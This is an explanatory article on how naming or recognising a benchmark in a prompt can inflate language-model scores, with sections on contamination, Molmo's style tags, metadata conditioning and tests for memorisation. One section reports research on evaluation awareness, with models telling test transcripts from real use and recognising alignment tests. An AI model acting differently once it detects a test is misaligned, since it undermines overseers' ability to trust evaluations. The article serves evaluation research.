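# Benchmark-identity cues in prompts: how to tell whether naming or recognising a test raises a model's score

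## What a benchmark-identity cue is

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare language models. The prompt is the text a model receives for each question. A benchmark-identity cue is anything in the prompt that identifies the benchmark or lets the model infer it. The most obvious cue is the benchmark's name. For example, a prompt might begin "This question is from GSM8K", which is a popular set of school arithmetic problems. A model may also recognise a benchmark from the format or wording of its questions.

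This matters because developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which includes a lot of material about benchmarks, such as their questions, papers that report scores, worked solutions, and complaints about wrong answers. A model can learn habits from that material that help on one benchmark and little else. If a cue triggers those habits and the score rises, someone who reads the score as a measure of arithmetic may overestimate the model's ability.

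### Items, gold labels and templates

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. Its gold label, or gold answer, is the answer that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct, which the grader has and the model does not. In SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the items are 500 real bug fixes from twelve Python projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the model gets the project's code from before the fix and the report of the problem. The grader withholds the original human fix (the "gold patch") and the tests that came with it. A model's fix counts as correct if it passes the tests, whether or not it resembles the gold patch.

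Testing software inserts each item into a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps for the item's contents. Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, gives an example from SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia articles. The template turns a database record with separate fields into running text, with the parts labelled "Title", "Context", "Question" and "Answer". Other labels would work as well, but once many people have used the same ones, the layout itself becomes a sign of the benchmark.

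A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. The model cannot have read in training a question written after that date, so testers put particular weight on recent questions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model research, describes an early example in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, showed a "cliff like decline" on medium and hard competition problems that dated from after its cutoff. Part of such a decline can come from the newer problems being harder, so the comparison is more reliable when the older and newer problems are closely matched in difficulty.

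A benchmark also needs label conventions, which are its own rules for what counts as the right answer where a sensible reader could answer otherwise. Suppose an item asks how many bolts are in 40 boxes of 30, the gold answer is "1200", and the grader requires an exact character match. A model that replies "1,200" has multiplied correctly but gets no credit, because the benchmark's convention rules out the comma.

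Real conventions can be much harder to guess. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review by engineers of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5 percent of them, the tests checked for details that the problem description did not require. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. The engineers picked the 138 because a model struggled with them, so the percentage is weak evidence about the other 362. Even if none of those had the fault, it would affect about 49 problems, or a tenth of the benchmark.

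### The cues, from open to hidden

Cues range from a name that anyone can see to a manner of phrasing that few people would notice. They also differ in how much else a tester disturbs by taking them out. (A split, in the second row, is one of the parts into which makers divide a dataset, usually one for training and one for testing.)

| Cue | Example | What else goes when a tester removes it |
|---|---|---|
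| Dataset name | "GSM8K" in the instructions | Very little, if the rest of the prompt stays as it was |
| Split name | "test split" beside the question | An open statement that this is a test |
| Item number | `django__django-11099` | Sometimes real information, here the name of the software project |
| Standard header | "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy" | The subject and the form of the task |
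| Answer format | A final number after four hash marks | The mark by which the grader finds the answer |
| Column names | "sepal_length" in a table of flower measurements | The meaning of the figures |
| Style of the questions | Two-sentence stories in which somebody buys, shares or loses things | The wording, and perhaps the difficulty |

The dataset's name is the easiest cue to study, because a tester can delete it and leave the task intact. It may also be an unusually strong cue for some models, since a few developers have trained on examples tagged with the dataset's name. Published experiments on the other cues tend to change several things at once. For instance, OpenAI reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, reproduced the problem text and the gold patch of a SWE-bench Verified item when the only task detail in the prompt was the item number. But the prompt also named the benchmark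 and asked for the text verbatim, and an automated questioner had up to 15 turns per item to find a prompt that worked. The case shows recall from several cues combined, but it doesn't measure how the item number affects a score.

Column names raise a similar difficulty. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) made "obfuscated" copies of public data tables by renaming the columns f1, f2 and so on and replacing the categories with codes. This hides which table it is, but it also hides that a column holds ages or incomes, which an analyst would legitimately want to know. A lower score on the obfuscated copy therefore does not by itself show that the names acted as identity cues.

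### How a cue can raise a score

A cue can make a model follow a benchmark's label convention. The model given the name "GSM8K" leaves out the comma because the final numbers had none in the many GSM8K solutions in its training data. This can happen even if the question about bolts was not in that data, and the cue does not improve the model's multiplication.

Item recall is different because the model answers a particular question from memory of that question. An item number might help the model retrieve that memory, and a benchmark's name might narrow the search among similar problems. In practice, recall and convention can overlap. OpenAI describes a problem whose tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and placed its introduction at about the right version of the software. The model had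 learned the unstated rule from something it had read about the project, possibly the release notes rather than the benchmark. Nobody varied a cue in that case, so it shows the kind of knowledge a cue could bring out, but not whether one did.

A cue may also give the model no information about the answer and only change how much the model works or how it sets out its reply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, notes that higher reasoning effort generally improves performance. If the name of a hard mathematics contest leads a model to reason for longer, it generally gets more answers right. If the name leads the model to put its answer on a separate line, the grader finds more of the answers that were already right. A cue can also lower the score, because a model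 that recognises a multiple-choice test may give only a letter when some working would have helped.

Only some of this is score inflation, the part of a score that would not carry over to new questions testing the same ability. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Statisticians usually worry about the gap between the two because a benchmark is a limited sample. Prior exposure creates another gap by improving the model's performance on the published questions more than on unpublished ones, and a larger sample of the same kind would not close it.

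In an invented example, a model gets 70 of 100 arithmetic items right without the benchmark's name and 78 with it. Of the eight extra marks, five come from dropping the comma in the answer, two from item recall and one from longer working. The two marks from recall are inflation by any definition, because recall would not help on new questions of equal difficulty. The mark from longer working is a real gain if users can get the same effort by asking for it. The five marks from dropping the comma are disputed, because the model already had the arithmetic right and people disagree about whether knowing a benchmark's rules counts as inflation. So as few as two of the eight points may be inflation.

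A model that recognises an item from its wording will recall the answer whether or not the prompt names the benchmark. Its scores with and without the name will then be the same, and both will be too high, so equal scores do not rule out recognition.

### Contamination, recall and recitation

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways this happens: copies of the benchmark's files; blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce the problems; question-and-answer collections that developers use in later training; and deliberate inclusion to raise a leaderboard score.

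Li separates contamination with the questions only from contamination with questions and answers, and considers the second generally worse, since a model can then store each question with its answer. In *DCR*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) report results that complicate that ranking. They further trained language models on chosen texts and tested them on benchmarks including LIAR2, where the task is to sort short statements into six degrees of truthfulness. A small model, InstructLM-500M, started at 14.55 percent. Its score rose to 22.34 with general news and research papers on fake news, 26.09 with papers about the dataset, 30.23 with the dataset's statements without labels, and 32.09 with labelled statements. Text containing no benchmark items was thus enough to produce about two thirds of the total gain. On GSM8K, questions alone raised the same model's score from 5.08 to 11.90 percent,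 while questions with answers raised it only to 9.63.

The LIAR2 starting score is below the one in six expected from random guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form. Part of its gain may therefore have come from learning that form. Xu and colleagues also varied the training text, not the cues in the prompt. Their results bear on what a model can gain from reading such text, but a tester still has to find out what triggers that gain.

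A model can learn a benchmark's rules by reading its annotation guidelines, the instructions human labellers follow to decide each case. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) calls this guideline contamination. The guidelines are often on the web even when the data is not free, as with ACE05, a dataset that requires a paid licence. Guideline contamination is the closest published idea to a learned label convention. Sainz and colleagues argue that it gives a model an advantage, but they do not measure that advantage.

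Contamination is also distinct from verbatim memorisation, the ability to reproduce a text word for word. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 papers in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* and found that verbatim memorisation takes repeated exposure, so a model may be unable to recite an item it was trained on. Silvestri and colleagues tested models on Adult, a widely used table of census records. Six models failed to complete any of 250 rows correctly, which they consider misleading because the dataset is so common. Their own multiple-choice test, which asks a model to pick the true row or the true missing values from five options, found contamination in four of eight public tables. Their threshold was low, since a model only had to do significantly better than random guessing, and they accept that beating a guesser who knows how common each value is would be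 stronger evidence.

Contamination does not always raise scores much, either. Li collects comparisons between items that had copies in the training data and clean items, which did not. GPT-3 did only 1 to 2 percent worse on the clean items of two benchmarks, whereas a large Llama model from Meta scored 63.5 on the clean items of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and 78.8 on the contaminated ones. Contamination may not account for all of that larger gap, because the items that circulate most on the web may also be easier.

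### Knowing that it is a test and knowing which test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it knows which test it is taking. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked them to tell which came from tests and which from ordinary use. The models' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen ordinary one, was between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The only possible verdicts were "evaluation" and "deployment", so a model could do well without being able to name any benchmark. The experiment did not measure whether recognising a test affects benchmark scores.

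A model can also identify the type of test, which is a middle step between the two kinds of knowledge. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could recognise tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and often understood their precise purpose.

Some apparent test awareness is only a response to formatting. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested open models on prompts whose benchmark formatting did not indicate whether they were tests. The AUROC of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts. The model labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test, including requests meant to represent ordinary use.

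A model that knows only that it is being tested may be more careful or more long-winded, but it won't know from that to leave out the comma. For that, it has to know the particular benchmark, or at least the family of benchmarks with that rule. A dataset's name usually reveals both that the prompt is a test and which test it is, so a higher score with the name present does not by itself show which information caused the increase.

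A tester first checks what the model has learned about the benchmark, partly through dataset inference, a statistical test of whether a whole dataset, not a single example, was part of the training data. The tester then checks whether the model recognises the benchmark when nobody names it. Next, a name ablation compares scores on the same questions with and without the benchmark's name. The tester then measures how much of the score remains on disguised items (benchmark questions altered so that they are harder to recognise but need the same answer) and fresh items (new questions written to the benchmark's rules after the training data ended). Two more runs follow. One states the answer rules openly, and the other separates the effect of naming the benchmark from the effect of telling the model that it is being tested. Finally, the tester combines the results and reports the score.

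## How a dataset name can change a model's answers

The clearest cases of a dataset name changing a model's answers come from models that developers trained to respond to the name. The best documented is Molmo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that answer questions about images. Its developers wanted it to score well on academic benchmarks and be enjoyable to talk to, but the answers that suit a benchmark often don't suit a person.

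### Molmo's style tags

Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, fine-tuned Molmo (trained it further on example tasks) on a mixture of their own new data and the training questions of 16 academic datasets. The academic answers are usually very short, and some follow odd rules. ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, uses numbers without commas, and another dataset, about scanned documents, requires text copied word for word. A model that learned these habits would also use them when answering ordinary users.

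They solved this by putting a "style tag" in front of academic questions. Every question from the dataset VQA v2.0, for example, began with "vqa2:". Most of the conversational data had no tag. Because the training data had terse answers after tags and fuller answers without them, the model learned to use each dataset's style only when given its tag. A-OKVQA, which has both multiple-choice and open questions, got a separate tag for each kind.

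Another prefix in the same project, which specified a length rather than a dataset, illustrates how closely a model can follow such a signal. When Molmo learned to describe images, most prompts included a number that roughly indicated the length of the description, as in "long_caption_83:". The developers left the number out of a tenth of the prompts so that the model would keep a sensible default. After training, descriptions were on average within 10 characters of the requested length. A low number made the model mention fewer things, which reduced the share of the image's content that it covered but could raise the share of its statements that were correct. Changing only the prefix therefore changed the model's measured performance.

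The developers also used the style tags when they tested Molmo on benchmarks. If a benchmark had its own tag, they included it. For benchmarks with no questions in the training mixture, they used the VQA v2.0 tag where the benchmark expected a short answer and the A-OKVQA tag for multiple choice. Molmo's published benchmark scores therefore come from prompts that contain an identity cue. The developers left the tags out when they had about 870 people compare the answers of different models.

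Deitke and colleagues compared many versions of Molmo, with different image encoders, training data and methods of counting objects, but they reported no score without the tags, so the published results don't show how much the tags contributed. The largest Molmo model got 87.3 percent on ChartQA, and an unknown part of that score may come from leaving out commas. Deitke and colleagues warn that how well a model fits a benchmark's answer style can significantly affect its performance, and that details of the test procedure can change a score by as much as 10 percent.

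A tag borrowed from another benchmark can still help. Putting "vqa2:" in front of a question from a different benchmark can work because many benchmarks require the same kind of short answer. So if a tester tries a wrong name as a comparison and the score rises, the name may have worked through a convention the two benchmarks share, rather than by identifying the dataset.

The successor model keeps the method but may rely less on dataset names. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molmo2*, use style tags for academic datasets with short answers or captions. Their example, "short video answer:", describes a style. Multiple-choice questions now come in a variety of wordings instead. This matters when judging a score, because a user who wants a short answer might well ask for one and get the behaviour that the benchmark measured, but hardly any user would type "vqa2:". For images, Molmo2's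 developers followed Molmo's test procedure. The comparisons in their main text vary the data, the architecture and the training schedule, but not the tags.

### From parsers to prompts

The idea is older than chatbots. A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. It learns from a treebank, a collection of sentences whose structure people have marked by hand. A language may have several treebanks, which can differ in genre, regional variety, or whether they record speech or writing. Simply pooling them gives the parser more examples but mixes together the traits particular to each treebank.

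*Parser Training with Heterogeneous Treebanks* (2018) proposed treebank embeddings to pool the data while preserving the differences between treebanks. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program adjusts during training. In the version described in *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Embeddings* (van der Goot, Üstün and Plank, 2021), each treebank has its own embedding, which the parser attaches to every word of every sentence from that treebank. The numbers come to represent whatever is distinctive about the treebank. In the 2018 experiments, this method often beat both simple pooling and training on a single treebank, as did adding a final round of training on each treebank separately. The average gains were 2.0 to 3.5 points of labelled attachment score, the percentage of words that a parser links to the right word by the right grammatical relation. Researchers mostly used the technique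 with an older type of neural network. *Parsing with Pretrained Language Models, Multiple Datasets, and Dataset Embeddings* (2021) then tested it in parsers built on large pretrained language models.

T5, a language model that Google released in 2019, learned many tasks, each marked in the input text by a short prefix such as "translate English to German:". Some prefixes contained the name of a dataset. Sentences from CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is grammatical, began with "cola sentence:". The prefix "vqa2:" similarly names a dataset of questions about images.

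The closest thing to a measurement of a dataset name's effect comes from named entity recognition, the task of finding the people, places and other entities in a text. In *UniversalNER*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted to train one model on many datasets whose label conventions contradict each other. For instance, ACE counts pronouns such as "she" as mentions of a person, and MultiNERD does not. When the two are combined, the same word sometimes has a label and sometimes doesn't, and nothing in the sentence explains why. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a line naming the dataset to the prompt. At test time, they kept the line for datasets the model had trained on and omitted it for unfamiliar ones.

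The researchers compared this model with one trained and tested without the line naming the dataset. The model given the names did better on most datasets, with larger gains on datasets that shared entity types with others, where definitions can conflict. Excluding rare types with erratic scores, two types gained more than 10 points of F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct entities it finds. "Facility" gained 22.0 points and "time" gained 12.4. Datasets define both types differently. ACE counts words like "it" and "which" as facilities when they refer to one, but another dataset, OntoNotes, does not. MultiNERD's times are well-defined periods such as Christmas, whereas OntoNotes also accepts "3 pm".

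This is good evidence that a name can supply a label convention, because the biggest gains came where the conventions clash. But it does not isolate the effect of the name at test time, because the two models were also trained differently. The model trained without names had to learn from labels that seemed to contradict each other, so some of the 22 points could come from names making the labels easier to learn. To find out, a tester would have to run the model trained with names on the same questions with the line naming the dataset deleted.

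Zhou and colleagues also show that a model can lose points over labelling conventions it has no way to infer. In the phrase "any asian cuisine around", their model marked "asian cuisine" as the cuisine, but the gold label was "asian" alone, so the answer got no credit. When they gave half credit for answers that overlapped with the gold label, the model's average on seven unfamiliar datasets rose from 53.4 to 56.7, and ChatGPT's rose from 47.5 to 50.9. Some of those near misses must have been real mistakes, but a few points depend on where a dataset's labels start and end.

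A dataset marker can also arise by accident. In *Beyond Boundaries* (2024), another project on entity recognition, all the training instructions from one dataset contained the same list of permitted labels. The models memorised the list and made too little use of the labels' meanings. To counter this, the project randomly varied the number and order of the labels. Since a list of labels is a normal part of such a prompt, a tester who deletes only the dataset's name would leave this cue in place.

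### Source labels in ordinary training

Most language models are first pretrained to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Dataset names can act as labels there too, even if nobody intends them to. A web page with "GSM8K" in its heading may go on to show solutions in that dataset's format, and a model that has read many such pages can learn to expect the format after the name.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested a controlled version of the same arrangement in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90 percent of training, they put each document's web domain before its text, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and trained the model to predict only the text. They removed the domains for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by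 current standards. It averaged 56.7 percent on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 percent for a model with standard training on the same amount of text.

In the more relevant experiment, which came after training, Gao and colleagues made up a suitable web address for each benchmark, without trying out alternatives. For OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, they used "www.factquizmaster.com". Adding the addresses to the prompt raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2 for the model trained with web addresses, but only from 55.7 to 55.8 for the standard model. Within each model, the questions and weights stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the cue. However, the cue is an invented website that suggests a type of text, not the name of a benchmark.

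Half a point is small, but the prompts in those tests also contained five worked examples, which already show the model what kind of answer to give. Without examples, the effect was much larger. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model trained with web addresses scored 54.7 percent with no address in the prompt, 60.9 percent with a trivia website's address and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A cue may matter less when the rest of the prompt carries the same information, but Gao and colleagues also used different addresses in the two experiments, which could explain some of the difference.

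Source cues can affect a model after ordinary training, even though the invented quiz website had almost no effect on the standard model. When Gao and colleagues had both models write freely, starting from Wikipedia's address made the text less toxic in each case, though the effect was stronger in the model that had trained with addresses. The standard model had evidently learned something about what sort of writing goes with Wikipedia. An invented quiz website may also be a weaker cue than a famous benchmark's name, which appears on thousands of pages next to the benchmark's own questions, but the experiment can't settle that.

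A label doesn't need to mean anything to be useful in training. Gao and colleagues replaced each web address with a random string and got the same 56.7 percent average. They conclude that the addresses mainly help by grouping documents from the same source. By that reasoning, a string like "GSM8K", which means nothing in ordinary English, could group text as well as a descriptive name. The model had never seen the made-up quiz website, so that address must have worked through the meaning of its words instead.

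They also trained a model with addresses throughout, without the final stage that removed them. When they tested it without addresses, it averaged 50.3 percent, 5.4 points below the standard model. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the gap was 13.9 points. If someone removes the tag from a model that has always had one, the score may therefore fall because the tag supplied the benchmark's rules or simply because the model has never had to work without it. A drop alone does not show that the tag supplied the rules. Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the experiments did not cover the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

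Training with labels may also make a model worse at working out a text's source when the label is missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied this with artificial languages, where the experimenters know which hidden rules produced each text. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring those rules from a short, unlabelled prompt, but they caught up when the prompts were longer. Many benchmark questions are only a sentence or two long, so a model trained with labels might depend heavily on the dataset's name.

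### A formula for the effect

These findings suggest that two things matter: how confidently the model can place a question, and what it does once it has placed it. A simple formula separates them:

p(y | x, c) = Σ_d p(d | x, c) × p(y | x, d)

Here x is the question, c is the cue (which may be absent), d is a dataset that the question might come from, and y is an answer. The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y when given the question and the cue. The right side is the sum, written Σ_d, of the product for every possible dataset.

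p(d | x, c) is the weight the model in effect gives to dataset d after seeing the question and the cue. Without a cue, it measures how strongly the model recognises the dataset from the question alone. The weights add up to 1, and one of the options for d must be "no particular benchmark". p(y | x, d) is the probability of the answer if the model follows the habits it has learned for dataset d. In the example of the 40 boxes of 30 bolts, the model may write "1200" if it takes the question for a GSM8K problem and "1,200" if it takes the question for a shopkeeper's request. Adding the name "GSM8K" shifts weight from the shopkeeper to the benchmark, which makes "1200" more likely.

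The formula is an idealisation that describes how a language model's answers would behave if the model contained a list of datasets with a probability for each. A language model has no such list and computes the next piece of text. Developers build in an explicit dataset label only in systems like the treebank parsers.

It also assumes that the cue c affects the answer only by changing the model's view of which dataset d it faces. This fails if the name leads the model to work for longer, or makes it more careful by revealing that the question is a test. So a tester who finds that the name has an effect can't assume that the dataset's conventions explain all of it.

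Many testers record the model's most probable answer instead of drawing answers at random. If the probability of "1200" on some question rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and "1,200" remains more likely, the recorded answer stays the same. If it rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the recorded answer changes to "1200". For a score over many questions, it is therefore easier to treat recognition as either happening or not on each item, and to consider the share of items on which it happens, as the example below does.

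### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. On 20 percent of a benchmark's items, a model gets credit only if it follows a particular label convention. It answers 85 percent of the other items correctly whether or not it has identified the dataset. On the convention items, it is right 90 percent of the time if it has identified the dataset and 20 percent of the time if it has not.

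Without the name, the model identifies the dataset on 30 percent of the items. Its accuracy on convention items is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and its total score is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.762, or 76.2 percent. With the name, it identifies the dataset on 90 percent of the items. Its accuracy on convention items rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and its total score rises by 8.4 points to 84.6 percent.

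A shorter way to calculate the gain from the name is to multiply three quantities: the share of items that a convention decides (0.2), the difference that identification makes on those items (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7), and the rise in identification that the name causes (0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6). The product is again 0.084.

Now suppose that the questions have such a distinctive style that the model identifies the dataset 95 percent of the time without being given its name. Adding the name raises this to 99 percent and changes nothing else.

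| Share of items on which the model identifies the dataset | Accuracy on convention items | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 72.0% |
| 30% | 41.0% | 76.2% |
| 90% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| 99% | 89.3% | 85.9% |

The name now adds only about 0.6 points (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.0056). On a 500-item benchmark, that is about three answers, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. Yet a model that never identified the dataset would score 72.0 percent, so recognition as a whole adds about 13 points. A name ablation would miss nearly all of that effect.

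### Why a null result is hard to read

A null result in a name ablation (no detectable difference in score) shows only that the product of the three quantities is small. Few items may depend on a convention, the model may follow the conventions just as well without identifying the dataset (for instance, because the prompt quotes the benchmark's annotation guidelines), or it may identify the dataset even without the name. Only the last possibility should worry someone concerned about recognition, because recognition could then be raising the score in both runs.

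Van der Goot and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with treebank parsers. They gave one set of parsers the true source of each sentence and another set a source guessed by a simple program that looked only at short sequences of words and characters. If the program guesses well, the true label should add little. The table shows their results for two groups of treebanks, one of English and one of Afrikaans, German and Dutch. The last three columns give labelled attachment scores.

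| Treebank | Accuracy of the guesses | No source label | Guessed label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 1.00 | 78.95 | 80.44 | 79.98 |
| German | 1.00 | 78.96 | 79.35 | 79.39 |
| Dutch (Alpino) | 0.96 | 84.41 | 84.74 | 84.97 |
| English (EWT) | 0.91 | 82.60 | 82.82 | 83.42 |
| Dutch (Lassy) | 0.88 | 81.59 | 81.52 | 81.89 |
| English (LinES) | 0.77 | 75.06 | 77.14 | 79.20 |
| English (GUM) | 0.71 | 80.32 | 80.58 | 82.77 |

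Using the true label instead of the program's guess raised the score by about 2 points where the program guessed poorly, as it did for LinES and GUM, and made almost no difference where it guessed almost perfectly. The same pattern holds on average across the larger set of treebanks in the parsing experiment. The true label beat the guess by 2.45 points in groups that shared a language, but by only 0.71 in groups that mixed languages, where van der Goot and colleagues think the guesses were probably better.

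For both Afrikaans and German, the true label adds nothing to the guess, so the last two columns look alike. But a guessed label raised the score over no label by about 1.5 points for Afrikaans and only 0.4 for German. The Afrikaans parser seems to have benefited from information about the source, which the guess already provided. The German parser had less to gain from that information. A tester who only switches the true label on and off, with the guess always present, could not tell these cases apart.

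The comparison is an imperfect analogy. Each column comes from separately trained parsers, and the wrong guesses were used in training as well as testing. Parsers given no label can still pick up clues about the source from the words themselves, so their scores may still reflect recognition. Differences of a few tenths of a point between parsers may be noise, even though these scores are averages of three runs.

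A name can also have no effect because the model has not learned to associate anything with it. Van der Goot and colleagues tested their parsers on treebanks kept out of training, labelling each sentence with the most similar treebank the parser did know. Across 53 treebanks, the labels raised the average score from 53.80 to 53.87. Knowing whether the model has learned anything about a benchmark therefore helps a tester interpret comparisons with and without its name.

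## Checking what the model has learned about the benchmark

A tester starts by looking for signs that the model was trained on the benchmark. If the developer has published the training data, the tester can search it for the benchmark's items, but this is seldom possible. In October 2024, Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard and found that none of the developers had disclosed the training data. Testers usually have to rely on the model's behaviour instead.

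### Asking a model to finish an item

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, show a model the beginning of a dataset item and ask for the rest in two ways. In the "guided instruction", they name the dataset and split and ask for the rest exactly as it appears there. In the "general instruction", they mention no dataset and ask only for an ending that fits. A model that has memorised the dataset should come closer to the real ending when given the dataset's name.

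One of their examples comes from WNLI, a set of paired texts that tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The opening text describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." The prompt also gives the gold label, "entailment", meaning the missing text follows from the opening. With the guided instruction, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", exactly as in the dataset. With the general instruction, it wrote a longer sentence of its own about where the cat was after the chase.

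To judge a whole split, Golchin and Surdeanu drew ten items at random and collected both completions for each. They scored the completions by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and by BLEURT, a trained model's rating of how close two texts are in meaning. They then used a bootstrap test to check whether the guided completions scored significantly better. The test makes 10,000 random draws of ten items from the original ten, with repeats allowed, to estimate how easily chance could produce the difference.

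They also tried a method that needs only the guided completions. They gave GPT-4 a few examples that people had judged, then had it compare each completion with the original. They counted the split as contaminated if GPT-4 found one exact copy or two near-exact copies among the ten. Two human experts applied the same rule to the same completions.

The table gives ROUGE-L scores for seven datasets, using the validation splits for RTE and WNLI and the test splits for the rest. A dagger marks a significant gain.

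| Dataset | GPT-4, general → guided | Experts found copies | GPT-3.5, general → guided | Experts found copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.16 → 0.16 | No | 0.13 → 0.14 | No |
| AG News (news items) | 0.16 → 0.37† | Yes | 0.10 → 0.20† | No |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 0.15 → 0.16 | No | 0.11 → 0.14† | No |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 0.31 → 0.34 | No | 0.23 → 0.31 | No |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 0.36 → 0.63† | Yes | 0.32 → 0.42† | No |
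| SAMSum (chat summaries) | 0.12 → 0.15 | No | 0.13 → 0.17 | No |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.23 → 0.38† | Yes | 0.18 → 0.23 | Yes |

In the training splits, the experts found that GPT-4 had copied items from IMDB, AG News, RTE and WNLI, and that GPT-3.5 had copied none. The GPT-4 judge agreed with the experts on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5. Both worked from the same completions, and neither could check the verdicts against OpenAI's training data.

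Golchin and Surdeanu ran one check in which they knew the model had seen the data. In separate runs, they trained GPT-3.5 further on 100 training items from each of AG News, RTE and XSum, and each time the model then produced at least one exact copy. However, they had put the dataset's name and split at the top of every training text, whereas a web page may reproduce a question without naming its source. Fu and colleagues note that name-based tests can miss contamination when training has not preserved the link between a question and its dataset's name.

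### What a gain from the name can mean

Golchin and Surdeanu's two instructions differ in more than the names, as their list of prompts shows. Only the guided instruction requires the exact text of the dataset. For WNLI, the general instruction requires a sentence that stands in the right logical relation to the opening, which encourages the model to write something new. The comparison therefore changes several cues together and does not isolate the name, so it does not support their conclusion that "the improvement can only be explained by contamination", which assumes that only the names differ.

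The results for GPT-3.5 also count against the conclusion. Its ROUGE-L score rose significantly on six splits where the experts found no copies (both splits of AG News, Yelp and WNLI). It did not rise significantly on the XSum test split, the only one where they found copies. The ROUGE-L comparison matched the experts on only 7 of 14 splits.

Genre and style could explain the six gains. A model that associates "Yelp" with customer reviews will write more like a customer when the prompt includes the name, and some of its words will match the real review. Weak memorization of the items could have the same effect, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Golchin and Surdeanu accept that even a significant gain may come from completions that people wouldn't consider copies.

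An exact copy of a short item may not show that the model had read it before. Golchin and Surdeanu gave GPT-4 the WNLI item again with the wrong label, "not entailment", and it wrote "The dog waited at the top." They take this as evidence that the label helps to prevent false alarms. It also suggests that GPT-4 had learned the pattern of WNLI items, which repeat the last clause and replace the pronoun with either the right noun or the wrong one. A model that knew this pattern could produce the correct text for an item it had never read. Knowing a pattern is much less likely to explain an IMDB example in which GPT-4 reproduced the rest of a long film review word for word.

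Knowledge of a dataset's style is worth looking for because naming the dataset could lead the model to use that knowledge on new items too. But overlap with the original text doesn't measure accuracy. The prompts for the labelled datasets included the gold label, so a perfect completion shows that the model can produce the question but doesn't show whether it remembers the answer.

A tester can easily improve the design by asking for the exact text in every version of the prompt and changing only the name. One version would name WNLI, another a different set of sentence pairs such as RTE, and a third would say only "a dataset". If RTE's name helps as much as WNLI's, the model is probably using what it knows about this kind of dataset. Ten items are also too few to detect a modest difference.

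### Why testing one item at a time fails

Another approach uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it trains on, so an item the model predicts unusually well may have been one of them. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a single text was in the training data.

But a model also predicts easy or commonplace texts well. Min-K% is meant to reduce this problem by using only the least likely words in each text, on the assumption that unfamiliar texts contain more words the model finds surprising. It seemed to work on Wikipedia articles, with an AUROC of about 0.7, but Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed in *LLM Dataset Inference* that this figure was misleading. The articles from the training data all dated from before 2023 and the others from after, so the method could succeed by detecting newer subjects.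 When they compared Wikipedia texts from the same period, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

They then replaced the older articles with texts that the developers had held out of training. The model had now been trained on neither group, but the method still separated them with an AUROC of 0.7 because it was detecting the date of the texts.

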